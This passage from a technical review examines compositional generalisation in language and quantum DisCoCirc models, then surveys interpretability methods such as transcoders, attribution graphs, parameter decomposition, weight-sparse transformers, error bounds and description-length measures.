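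The most detailed evidence on length and new combinations comes from *DecompSR* (McPheat, Kaur and colleagues, 2025), which adapted Hupkes and colleagues' tests to language models. Each story describes the positions of objects on a grid, one pair at a time, in sentences such as "XIC is placed on the top of XAL". The model is then asked in which of eight directions one object lies from another. The number of hops, *k*, is the number of sentences the model has to chain together. The sentences are shuffled, and the prompt includes five solved examples. A logic program solves every item correctly, so faulty items can't explain a model's errors.

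| Hops | GPT-4o | o4-mini | o4-mini, sentences in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.39 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed accurate over more hops, but their accuracy had dropped significantly at 50 hops and was approaching chance at 100. McPheat and colleagues conclude that models don't achieve significant productivity.

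Three details complicate this conclusion. The solved examples had up to ten hops, so GPT-4o's drop at two hops can't be a failure to handle longer chains than it had been shown. GPT-4o also used only about six tokens (word fragments) per answer, too few to write out any working, whereas o4-mini used about 2,300 at ten hops. Finally, o4-mini could chain 50 steps fairly well when the sentences were in order, so much of its difficulty with the shuffled stories seems to come from finding the next relevant sentence rather than combining the relations.

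McPheat and colleagues compare ordered and shuffled stories to test for overgeneralisation, reasoning that a model might keep using an order-based strategy learned from its examples. Their notion of overgeneralisation differs from Duneau's, since a shuffled story breaks no rule of the task.

Their systematicity test replaced the direction words with invented ones such as "voure" and "eliam". The prompt gave each example story twice, once with the invented words and once in ordinary English, so that the model could work out what they meant. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 0.37 at one hop and 0.14 at two, which McPheat and colleagues read as a failure to compose. However, the test is weak evidence about recombination. A one-hop question requires no composition, so most of the drop comes from not knowing the words. o4-mini was about half as accurate with invented words as in English at one, two, five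 and ten hops. The prompt also looks inconsistent, since in one printed example "voure" corresponds to "on the right" in one sentence and to the 6 o'clock position in another.

The substitutivity results were better. Changing the objects' labels to first names, city names or nonsense words made little difference. Translating the stories mattered in one case, where o4-mini scored 0.95 on one-hop questions in Hindi but only 0.30 in Swedish.

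Tests from 2026 also find that accuracy falls with depth, although newer models usually fail later. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) gave six models logic problems of between 4 and 32 steps, with 30 problems at each depth. GPT-4o was close to random by depth 8 and DeepSeek-V3.1 by depth 20. Accuracy fell for all six, but later for the models with built-in reasoning. A much smaller model with four billion parameters still solved 40% at depth 28 after training on problems of this kind, and only one of the six matched it, so the drop depends partly on training. *Think Fast* (2026) finds that the best models can reliably follow a chain of five or six hops when they have to answer without written reasoning.

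Models can fail for reasons other than length. *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (2026) argues that some short inputs require a model to infer a new rule of combination, while a long input may only require it to repeat familiar actions. In one condition, only 10.8% of the items required outputs of unfamiliar length, yet every model solved fewer than 40% of the items. When the researchers removed the need to infer such rules, five models returned to roughly their normal accuracy or higher.

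How much a model reasons can also matter more than its release date. On 108 abstract puzzles in *A2RBench* (2026), GPT-5 solved 38% and used about 3,200 tokens on average, while the later GPT-5.4 solved 23% with about 1,000. A behavioural test measures a model together with its settings, so changing the reasoning budget may change the conclusion about the same network.

### When the test sentences are not new

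The factor measures generalisation only if the sentences in B are new to the model. If A and B both come from Q's table, Q gets 1.0 on each, so its factor is 0 and its score is perfect. A language model trained on a large part of the public internet may likewise have already seen many of the combinations a tester thinks are new.

*CompoST* (2025) explains why it is hard to check whether an expression is new to a model. The developers of many models don't publish their training data. When the data are public, researchers can search for exact matches but can hardly rule out paraphrases, because the datasets are so large. *CompoST* therefore tests systematicity rather than whether models understand expressions they have never seen.

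Researchers often generate test items from scratch to prevent a model from recalling whole answers. McPheat and colleagues, for example, build each story from a random walk across the grid, so a model is unlikely to have seen a particular 20-hop story before. But it may still have been trained on many problems of the same form.

Researchers can also test models without familiar words. *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (2025) trained and tested language models on syllogisms made of invented words, so that the models couldn't use knowledge of the world to reach the conclusions. The models were reasonably good at recursive reasoning but struggled with compositional generalisation. Similarly, *A2RBench* replaces the symbols in a task with unfamiliar ones and measures how much accuracy drops, as an indicator of how far a model relies on familiar tokens. However, as the "voure" example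 shows, a model may fail on invented words just because it hasn't learned them.

*Composition Collapse* (2026) deals with that problem by counting a failure to combine facts only if the model reliably recalls each fact on its own. This requirement excluded almost every case for three base models (models with no further training after learning to predict text), so their errors were very weak evidence about composition. Among the models that passed, two whose recall of the single facts was statistically indistinguishable differed sharply in how well they combined them. For chains of the same length, the structure of the task changed the failure rate by up to 66 percentage points.

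But a model that has learned the parts may also have seen the combination in training. To rule this out, researchers need control over the training data, which is easiest if they train a model themselves, as Hupkes and colleagues did and as Duneau did with small question-answering models.

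## One question-answering model examined from outside and by its parts

Duneau's question-answering models work on short stories in which people move between rooms and handle objects. The stories follow task 6 of bAbI, a set of synthetic reading-comprehension tasks that Weston and colleagues published in 2015. In an example from Duneau's slides *Compositionality in NLP* (2024), Andrew moves to the kitchen, Clara journeys to the park, and Andrew picks up the slippers. The question is "Is Andrew in the park?", and the right answer is no. Duneau built the models out of labelled parts, so it was possible to test them from outside and to take one apart.

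### From a story to an answer

The models use DisCoCirc, a framework by the researcher Bob Coecke in which grammar determines how the words connect and training determines what each word does. Every noun becomes a wire, and every verb becomes a box on the wires of the nouns it involves. The example story looks like this:

```
slippers ──────────────────────┌───────────┐──
                               │ picked up │
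Andrew   ──┌──────────┐────────└───────────┘──
           │ moved to │
kitchen  ──└──────────┘───────────────────────

Clara    ──┌──────────────┐───────────────────
           │ journeyed to │
park     ──└──────────────┘───────────────────
```

Because Andrew's wire runs through the whole story, each new sentence about him adds a box to it. Clara's box shares no wire with Andrew's boxes, so her sentence could come first or last without changing the diagram.

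In "moved to", the word "to" is a frame, a box with a hole in it, and "moved" fills the hole. Few kinds of computation can handle boxes with holes directly, so Duneau replaces each frame with ordinary boxes placed before and after whatever fills it.

The component map then assigns each box a function. In the quantum models, each noun wire carries one qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit. A qubit's state can be pictured as a point on or inside a sphere, and a measurement can perfectly distinguish two states at opposite points on the surface. Each box is a small quantum circuit with angles that are adjusted during training. Duneau simulated these circuits on an ordinary computer. In the neural models, each noun wire carries a list of numbers and each box is a small neural network.

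The two kinds of model also differ in how they put wires side by side. Two lists of numbers make a longer list, but two qubits can become entangled, which means that the states of the individual qubits don't fully describe their joint state.

To answer the question, the model compares two assertions, "Andrew is in the park" and "Andrew is not in the park". Each assertion has its own small diagram, which the model turns round and connects to the Andrew and park wires at the end of the story, discarding the other wires. The result is a number called the overlap, which measures how well the assertion matches the story. The model answers with the assertion that has the larger overlap.

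### Scores from outside

Duneau ran four of the five behavioural tests. The models are local by construction, so the localism test would have had nothing to find.

| Test | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | shorter stories | longer stories |
| Systematicity | a limited set of person–place pairings | more pairings from outside that set |
| Substitutivity | few verbs replaced by synonyms | more verbs replaced by synonyms |
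| Overgeneralisation | stories with up to half the answers falsified | the falsified stories, marked against the true answers |

For the first three tests, Duneau compared two quantum models and two neural ones. The quantum models had the same design, but one trained on a curriculum that began with easy stories and gradually added harder ones. One neural model was linear, with a single matrix for each box, and the other also applied non-linear functions.

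The four models performed about as well as one another on productivity and substitutivity. Their accuracy was about 0.90 to 0.97 on the training data and 0.70 to 0.80 on the test data, which gave compositionality scores of about 0.52 for productivity and 0.65 for substitutivity. The productivity score is barely above the 0.50 for random guessing, although the models were clearly better than chance on the longer stories, if much less accurate than on the shorter ones.

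On systematicity, both quantum models scored above 0.6, and neither neural model scored above 0.5. The non-linear neural model overfitted, meaning that it learned details of the training stories that didn't carry over to others, and its test accuracy fell to the level of guessing. The quantum models' accuracy stayed fairly flat as the pairings became less familiar.

It is hard to know how much of this gap comes from the quantum design. The neural models needed far more tuning to do well, and Duneau didn't have the time or computing resources to tune all of them fully. Better training settings might have narrowed the gap.

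The corrupted labels also suggested that the neural model was more prone to overfitting than the quantum model. The quantum model overgeneralised when up to 30% of the training answers were false, so it was mostly following a rule instead of memorising the exceptions. The neural model showed no clear trend. Even when Duneau trained it on correct answers only, its accuracy dropped on new stories of the same kind by about as much as when half the yes-or-no answers were flipped at random, which leaves no information in the labels about the right answer.

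Duneau's way of choosing models probably raised some scores. Training produces many versions of a model, and Duneau chose among them partly by their accuracy on a sample of the harder stories. The models didn't train on that sample, but the choice favoured versions that happened to generalise. When Duneau retrained the models on five different splits of the productivity data, the scores were generally somewhat lower, and those of the quantum model without a curriculum varied the most. Shorter training runs and smaller validation sets may explain part of the drop.

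### Comparing words and fragments

The outside tests showed that accuracy fell on longer stories, but not why. To find out, Duneau examined the parts of the quantum model trained for the productivity test. Its boxes are labelled with English words, so an analyst knows what each box should do and can check whether it does.

Duneau began with single words, measuring the overlap between their trained states or circuits. An overlap of 1 means two parts are the same, and 0 means they are as different as possible. The eight people ended up with nearly the same starting state, and so did the eight places. The four objects were more scattered, probably because they never affect the answer.

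The movement verbs "moved", "went", "travelled" and "journeyed" are synonyms in this task, but their boxes fell into two groups. The boxes in the larger group had almost no effect, so the change in a person's location came mostly from the boxes for "to". The verbs for picking things up and putting them down differed considerably from one another when compared directly. When Duneau compared only their effect on the question, the verbs for picking up were almost interchangeable, but those for putting down still varied.

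Duneau next compared story fragments in pairs, attaching the same assertion to both and measuring the overlap between the results. This removed differences irrelevant to the question.

The model got the simplest cases right. "Andrew moves to the park" matched "Andrew is in the park" almost perfectly. If nothing had happened to Andrew, the model correctly favoured "Andrew is not in the park", even though it had never trained on such a case, because every person in the stories does something. It was also right if Andrew had only picked something up or only put something down, but by a smaller margin in the second case.

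The model did less well on rules about who went where and when:

| Fragments compared | Expected overlap | Overlap found |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew goes to the park / nothing happens | low | very small |
| Andrew goes to the park / Andrew goes to the kitchen | low | close to 0 |
| Andrew goes to the park / Clara goes to the park | low | about 0 with the "not in the park" assertion, but large with "in the park" |
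| Andrew goes to the park, then the kitchen / the kitchen, then the park | low | fairly high |
| Andrew goes to the kitchen, then the park / Andrew goes to the park | high | about 0.5 |
| Andrew goes to the park, then Clara does / only Andrew goes to the park | high | about 0.5 |
| Clara goes to the park, then Andrew does / Andrew first, then Clara | high | low |

The fifth and sixth rows test whether the model can discard irrelevant information. If Andrew is in the park now, it doesn't matter that he was in the kitchen earlier or that Clara has joined him, but the model keeps traces of both. Duneau finds the first failure unsurprising because the circuits are unitary and therefore reversible. One can always recover the input of such a circuit from its output, so the circuit itself can't erase Andrew's earlier location.

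However, an overlap of 0.5 doesn't prove that the model will answer wrongly. The answer depends on which of the two assertions fits better, and a change in one overlap may not reverse their order. Duneau points out that comparing fragments under different assertions would show whether the changes go in the right direction, but didn't run that comparison.

### "Is somebody in the park?"

From these comparisons, Duneau concluded that the model had learned to answer something close to "Is somebody in the park?" instead of "Is Andrew in the park?". In the example story, Clara is in the park and Andrew isn't, so the two questions have different answers. (As the model also has trouble with the order of Andrew's visits, "Has somebody been in the park?" might be closer still.)

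If this diagnosis is right, the model should go wrong on whole stories when other people visit the place in the question. Duneau checked this by counting the "confounding" sentences in each story, which mention that place but possibly a different person. (If the right answer is yes, the count includes the sentence that makes it so, so it is at least one.) Grouping the stories by this count approximately separated the model's successes from its failures. When somebody else was in the place, the model tended to be wrong, and its most common mistake was to answer yes when the right answer was no.

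The diagnosis also explains the low productivity score. Longer stories have more room for other people to visit the park, so answering the wrong question produces more errors, and story length itself needn't be the problem. Duneau suggests that a bias in the shorter stories may also explain why the quantum model with a curriculum overfitted the most on this test, because the curriculum gave those stories extra weight.

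The clock model R failed for a similar reason, because a wrong function for "mirror" also fitted its training sentences. Here, in stories where nobody but Andrew visits the park, a question about Andrew has the same answer as a question about anybody. More training stories of that kind wouldn't help, but stories with Clara in the park and Andrew elsewhere might.

Counting confounding sentences is an outside test because it requires only the stories, the correct answers and the model's answers. Someone with no access to the boxes could have found the same pattern, but they would have had to think of this way to divide the stories out of a great many, while the fragments gave Duneau a reason to try it.

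### A model whose boxes one can draw

An earlier model was small enough that researchers could see what each box did, as well as how similar it was to other boxes. Duneau, Bruhn and colleagues (2024) trained quantum DisCoCirc models on stories about people walking in *Scalable and interpretable quantum natural language processing*. In the simpler version, people walk north or south, turn around, follow someone, or go in the opposite direction of someone. The model's task is to determine whether two of them are going in the same direction.

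The training stories had at most eight people. The researchers then tested the model on stories with up to 20 people in simulation and up to 30 on H1-1, a quantum computer whose qubits are trapped ions. Exact simulation takes exponentially more computation as stories grow, so they planned to train the parts on small stories with ordinary computers and use quantum hardware only for large stories. H1-1 has 20 qubits, and the larger circuits fitted only because the compiler reused qubits that were no longer needed. Accuracy didn't drop significantly as the number of people increased.

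Each person in these stories has one qubit, so the researchers could draw a person's direction as a point on the sphere. The model represented north and south near opposite poles, and "turns around" as a rotation close to the correct 180 degrees. After 30 turns, the errors added up to an extra half-turn, or about 6 degrees per turn, so turning around 30 times had about the same effect as turning around once.

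"Follows" limits the error. It moves the follower's state towards the direction of the person in front, which also pulls both states back towards the nearest pole. Duneau and colleagues calculate that this works as long as nobody turns around more than 15 times in a row. By then the error is about 90 degrees, and the next "follows" is as likely to pull the state to the wrong pole as to the right one. The accuracy figures did not show this flaw.

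The version with four directions had a larger, hidden problem. A person's direction now takes two bits to specify, but hardware constraints still limited the model to one qubit for storing it. The drawings showed that north had ended up close to west, and south close to east. "Follows" then merged each pair, leaving the model with only two directions, one combining north and west and the other combining south and east.

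As a result, the model broke a rule about quarter turns. If Bob turns left and Alice then follows him, they should end up facing the same way as if Alice had followed Bob first and both had then turned left. In the model, the two orders led to clearly different states. Yet in noiseless simulation, its accuracy didn't decline on stories with up to 20 people. Few stories in the dataset end with the two people at right angles, so the model could get those wrong with little effect on its accuracy.

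The researchers confirmed this by adding a sentence to the end of each story. Adding a left or right turn lowered overall accuracy because many pairs of people who had been facing the same or opposite ways were now at right angles. Adding "turns around" made little difference. Adding "follows" or "goes in the opposite direction of" raised accuracy to 100% because these phrases determine how the two people's directions relate, regardless of the earlier sentences.

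The researchers defined "goes in the opposite direction of" as "follows" plus "turns around", and in the four-direction version they defined "turns around" as two left turns. Because they built these rules into the models, the rules aren't evidence of what the models learned.

The design of "follows" may also help explain why the bAbI model had such trouble forgetting. The "follows" circuit uses a spare qubit, and discarding it allows the model to lose information about the follower's previous direction. Duneau heavily restricted spare qubits in the bAbI models and proposes adding more in future work.

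Comparing fragments gives a shallower understanding than drawing the boxes. It can show that two fragments have similar effects without showing what those effects are, and it covers only the rules the analyst thinks to check. But it still works when each wire carries several qubits and the boxes become too complicated to draw. Duneau also expects it could be adapted to neural models.

### What each approach found

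Duneau tested the neural models only from outside. The tests showed that the models were weak on systematicity and tended to overfit, but Duneau didn't examine their internals, so the cause of the systematicity gap remains unknown. The outside tests also measured the size of the failure on longer stories, which can't be measured from the fragment overlaps.

The researchers found the confusion between Andrew and somebody, the drift in "turns around" and the collapse of four directions into two by examining the parts of the quantum models. This also let Duneau check the case in which nothing has happened to Andrew, which no story in the dataset could have tested. The researchers then checked the confusion and the collapse against the model's behaviour on whole stories.

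Both kinds of evidence come from the bAbI dataset, whose vocabulary has only 20 nouns and a dozen verbs for moving and handling objects. Duneau constructed the diagrams by hand, using a parser's output as a guide, so the experiments don't test whether a system could find the right structure in ordinary text. The fragment analysis covers a single trained model, and Duneau attributes its failures largely to the dataset and the small scale of the experiments. The analysis was possible because the model had a separate, labelled box for each word from the start, which most neural networks don't have.

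## Breaking down networks that were not built from labelled parts

Unlike Duneau's models, GPT-2, an early language model, has no labelled boxes for words. It is a transformer with two kinds of layers. Attention layers carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, using several units called heads that work in parallel. MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) are small networks that process each position separately. Every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read.

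A transformer's layers, heads and neurons are a ready-made syntax. The weights specify exactly what function each part computes, so the transformer is syntactically compositional relative to this syntax. But these are often the wrong parts for interpreting the network. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, possibly because of superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Other computations run across several heads or layers. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) points out that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate but needlessly long, and that its parts mix several meanings.

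### Rewriting a network into new parts

Gauderis and colleagues use the term "refinement" for rewriting a model into better parts. A refinement *R* replaces each box in the model's diagram with a diagram of new boxes. If *g* gives the functions of the old boxes and *g*′ those of the new ones, then every old box *f* must satisfy

$$g(f) = g'(R(f)).$$

On the clock, *R* can replace "jump" with two "step" boxes in a row and leave the other boxes unchanged. Both versions add 2 to the position, so every answer stays the same, and the number of different word boxes falls from three to two.

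Exact refinements of trained networks are hard to find, so Gauderis and colleagues allow a tolerance. They then require only that the function of the whole new diagram stays within a distance ε of the original. This loosens the equation in two ways, because the match becomes approximate and it no longer has to hold box by box. Gauderis and colleagues sort existing methods into five levels by how much of the match they keep:

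| Level | Example | What must match the original | What the method misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | saliency maps | nothing inside, as there is no new diagram | differences between models that compute the same function in different ways |
| 1 | attention heads | everything, as the original parts stay | units that cross the boundaries between parts, or lie within one part |
| 2 | transcoders | each part, within a tolerance | patterns that span several parts |
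| 3 | attribution graphs | the whole model's function, within a tolerance | which original part does which job |
| 4 | weight-sparse transformers | nothing, as this is a new model | how any existing model works |

A level 0 method gives clock models P and Q the same explanation, although P composes its parts and Q looks answers up in a table. At level 1, an analyst who studies heads one at a time will miss a computation that three heads share. At higher levels, the analyst has more freedom to choose natural parts but finds it harder to trace them back to the original network. At level 3, for instance, a claim about a particular layer needs extra support, such as the fact that the residual stream is a plain sum and so keeps the layers' contributions separable.

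### Transcoders

A transcoder is a wide substitute for one MLP in which only a few units are active at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, compute it from the MLP's input *x* in two steps:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. Each entry of *z* is the activation of one feature. The feature's row in *W*_enc determines which inputs activate it, and its column in *W*_dec is what it adds to the output. Training minimises

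$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - TC(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where the first term keeps the substitute close to the original and the second pushes most activations to 0. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse match.

The main benefit is that connections between features become easy to interpret. Ignoring attention, one feature's contribution to a later feature is its activation multiplied by the dot product of its output column and the later feature's input row. Only the activation depends on the text, so an analyst can learn something about the connection without running the model. For example, one GPT-2 feature responds most to the fragments "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that it detects Eastern European surnames.

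Dunefsky and colleagues tested such reasoning by studying features without looking at the text that activated them. In one case the connections pointed to an opening bracket, a surname, a year and a semicolon, so they guessed that the feature detects semicolons between citations, and the text confirmed this. They also examined 50 random transcoder features from a model with 410 million parameters and found a clear pattern in 41, a possible pattern in 8 and none in 1. For sparse autoencoders, an older method that reconstructs a layer's activations instead of imitating what the layer does, the counts were 38, 8 and 4.

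To measure faithfulness, they replaced one MLP with its transcoder and recorded how much worse the model's predictions got. At equal sparsity, transcoders did as well as or better than sparse autoencoders on all three models tested, which had up to 1.4 billion parameters. They also tested GPT-2 on one task, continuing "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a number above 37. When they kept only a few units of one important layer, transcoder features preserved performance better than the same number of neurons. But even the full transcoder didn't recover all the original performance, and one feature, which raised the probability of every year about equally, made it worse. The method also takes attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why a head attends to one word instead of another.

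### Attribution graphs

Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one, so a single feature can represent a computation spread across several MLPs rather than one.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes how researchers build an attribution graph from these features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists these steps:

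1. Replace all the MLPs with the transcoder's reconstructions.
2. Choose a prompt and run the original model on it.
3. Fix the attention patterns and the normalisation (the rescaling of activations between layers) at the values from that run.
4. Add a correction at each layer for whatever the reconstruction got wrong.

The graph then shows how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output. On the chosen prompt, the replacement matches the original exactly, but the corrections guarantee this whatever the features are. Even a transcoder that always output 0 would match, because the corrections would supply the entire MLP output. A graph for one prompt also isn't a component map, because its corrections and attention patterns apply only to that prompt.

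Leaving out the corrections is more informative. When reconstructions fully replaced the original activations, the model's top prediction matched the original model's on only about 50% of prompts from the Pile, a large collection of text. *DifFRACT* (2026) uses a similarly strict test on an image generator, replacing all 32 MLPs at once without correction.

The replacement score is a common measure for graphs with corrections. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines it as the fraction of the influence from input to output that flows through the graph's grouped features. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for building these graphs, reaches about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The corrections are still in place when the score is calculated, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean the features alone would give the right answer 80% of the time.

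### Splitting the weights

Transcoders substitute a new kind of function for the network's own. Parameter decomposition keeps the network's weights and splits them up. Braun and colleagues treat all the weights as one long list of numbers and look for several lists that add up to it. Their method, APD (Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition), trains these parts towards three goals:

- together, the parts sum to the original weights;
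- any single input needs as few of them as possible;
- each part is simple, which means that it involves few layers and few directions within them.

Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue. Ideally, one part would hold that fact, even if the part is spread over many layers, and an analyst could delete it without changing the network's output on any input that doesn't require the fact.

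The first goal, that the parts sum to the original weights, is stricter than matching outputs, because networks with different weights can behave the same way. Braun and colleagues tested APD on three toy networks whose correct parts they knew. One network compresses many input features into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs them. APD found one part per input feature in that network, and it recovered the correct parts in all three networks with a small error.

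APD is impractical for larger networks because each part takes as much memory as the entire network. It also works only within a narrow range of settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, use much smaller parts. They split every weight matrix *W* into a sum of very simple matrices:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top.$$

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which presents a later method of the same family, describes such a part as a mechanism that reads how far the input points in the direction *v* and writes that amount in the direction *u*.

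The next step is to find which parts the network needs for a given input. A small extra network predicts an importance between 0 and 1 for each part. During training, Bushnaq and colleagues multiply each part by a random number between its importance and 1, so a part with importance 1 stays whole, and they require the output to stay the same. A penalty pushes the importances towards 0. A part with importance 0 can be multiplied by any number from 0 to 1, so it must not affect the output at any of those scales. This method, SPD, recovered the known parts in all the toy networks from the APD work and in two harder ones.

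The random numbers matter because parts can cancel each other out. The clock sentence "step mirror mirror" ends at 1. Deleting both "mirror" boxes still gives 1, but deleting only one gives 3. An analyst who always deleted them together would conclude that neither has any effect.

Random deletions may still miss the most damaging combinations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore added an adversary that searches for them, among other changes. They applied this version, VPD, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the matrices that convert words to and from activations. Of the 38,912 parts they allowed for, about 10,000 were used, and an average of 205 were needed at each position in the text.

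| What runs | Prediction loss | Training compute at which the original had the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Less important parts scaled down at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

With only the parts marked as important, the model predicts text about as well as the original did roughly a tenth of the way through its training (last column), even though the losses look close.

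The adversary could do much more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the difference between the two models' predictions with the KL divergence, which is 0 when the predictions are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.84 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. They say the decomposition is clearly not robust to 160 steps or more, but argue that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable. In a post introducing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they wrote that adversarial deletion seemed important for identifying which parts really mattered, and that this casts some doubt on the faithfulness of subnetworks found by other means.

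VPD lost less accuracy than transcoders with the same number of active parts when all four MLPs were replaced at once, but this clear advantage disappeared when both methods were trained towards the same goal. VPD still performed better when the test differed from what it was trained for. It can also split attention layers, where it found parts that span several heads.

Gauderis and colleagues' table of levels doesn't include parameter decomposition, which seems to belong at both level 2 and level 3. All the parts together match the original network matrix by matrix, as at level 2. The much shorter explanation with 205 parts has to match only the final output, as at level 3.

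### Training networks to have readable parts

Researchers can also train a new network so that its parts are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to 0. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections to explain.

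The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. They deleted as many units as possible while keeping the task loss at 0.15. Deleting a unit means fixing it at its average activation over the training text. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense transformers with the same overall loss.

One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has just 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron responds to both kinds of quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction. The circuit performs the task almost perfectly on its own. Across the tasks,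 performance fell severely when the researchers deleted the circuit for a task and kept the rest of the network.

Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a bracket detector's output over the preceding text. This suggested that a very long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list as if it were flat. The model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

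These explanations cover only what the components do in the tasks studied. For example, the main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. The researchers hand-picked circuits that seemed simple, and they acknowledge that fixing units at their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness. Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and run than dense models of comparable ability.

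Gao and colleagues studied an existing dense model by training a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. They changed the unit in the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark, then translated this change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quote rose steeply. The effect was weaker on a second task, and the researchers call these results preliminary.

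A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), studies single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, which isn't true of dense models.

### How errors add up

Most of these replacements are approximate, so it matters what happens when many slightly wrong parts work together. Suppose a network applies the functions *f*₁ to *f*ₙ in sequence, and we replace each one with an approximation. Assume that

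- part *i* is off by at most ε*ᵢ* on any input, and
- *fⱼ* stretches the difference between two inputs by at most a factor *Lⱼ*.

Let δ*ᵢ* be the distance between the original and the replacement after part *i*. There are two sources of error at this point. The original part would already have turned the earlier difference δ*ᵢ*₋₁ into a difference of up to *Lᵢ*δ*ᵢ*₋₁, and the approximation adds up to ε*ᵢ* of its own. So

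$$\delta_i \le L_i\,\delta_{i-1} + \varepsilon_i.$$

Both start from the same input, so δ₀ = 0. After three parts, the error is at most *L*₃*L*₂ε₁ + *L*₃ε₂ + ε₃. In general,

$$\delta_n \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i \prod_{j=i+1}^{n} L_j.$$

Each part's error is multiplied by the stretch factors of all the parts after it. With ten parts, each off by at most 0.01, the total error is at most 0.10 if every *L* is 1. If every *L* is 1.5, the limit is about 1.13, and the first part alone accounts for 0.38 of that. If every *L* is 0.5, the errors mostly fade and the limit is about 0.02.

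The walking model of Duneau and colleagues illustrates two of these cases. "Turns around" is a rotation, which preserves distances, so small errors add up over repeated turns, whereas "follows" shrinks those errors.

The formula qualifies a claim by Gauderis and colleagues. They call an explanation compositionally faithful if it is detailed enough to reconstruct the function of every part within a tolerance ε, and they say that such an explanation necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole. That is correct if ε is 0. Otherwise, the error in the whole can be much larger than the error in any part, depending on the stretch factors. These can easily exceed 1 in a transformer, because each layer adds its output to its input. If the output alone stretches differences by a factor of up to 0.5, the sum can stretch them by a factor of up to 1.5.

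The formula gives a worst case, and in practice some errors may cancel. But the formula assumes that ε*ᵢ* holds for the inputs the replacement actually receives. Standard transcoders are trained on the original model's activations, so they may be less accurate than they were in training once earlier errors have shifted those activations. Researchers also usually report average errors, which don't limit the worst case.

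*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an image classifier, which stayed close to its normal performance when transcoders replaced only late layers but got worse when they replaced every layer at all positions. Accumulating errors would explain this, but early layers may also be harder to imitate, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Training the replacement on the final output, as at level 3, controls δₙ directly, but the intermediate steps can then drift from the original.

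### Measuring simplicity in bits

Many sets of parts can match the same model, so an analyst also needs a reason to prefer one. Gauderis and colleagues use minimum description length, the principle that the best account is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down. They add up three costs:

- the wiring, which says how the boxes are connected;
- the parts, which means the function of each box;
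- the interpretation, which relates these functions to human concepts.

They group the first two as representation complexity and call the third interpretation complexity. Splitting a large box into smaller ones usually makes the parts simpler but the wiring more complex.

The worked example is a small classifier that identifies an animal and its colour. Its input is 64 numbers, in groups of 8, 24 and 32, and its output is a score for each of two animals and two colours. Each weight takes 8 bits, and each box or wire takes 16.

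| Version | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large box | 3 | 4 × 64 = 256 | 48 + 2,048 = 2,096 |
| Shared first stage | 10 | 128 + 8 + 72 = 208 | 160 + 1,664 = 1,824 |
| Separate colour path | 9 | 128 + 8 + 64 = 200 | 144 + 1,600 = 1,744 |

In the second version, a shared box turns the first 32 inputs into 4 numbers. The animal box reads only these 4 numbers, while the colour box also reads the last 32 inputs. The third version cuts the wire from the shared box to the colour box. This saves 80 bits, 16 for the wire and 64 for eight weights.

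Cutting the wire leaves the function unchanged only under a certain condition. Let *x* be the first 32 inputs and *y* the last 32, and let *F* be the matrix of the shared box. The colour scores before the cut are

$$A F x + B y,$$

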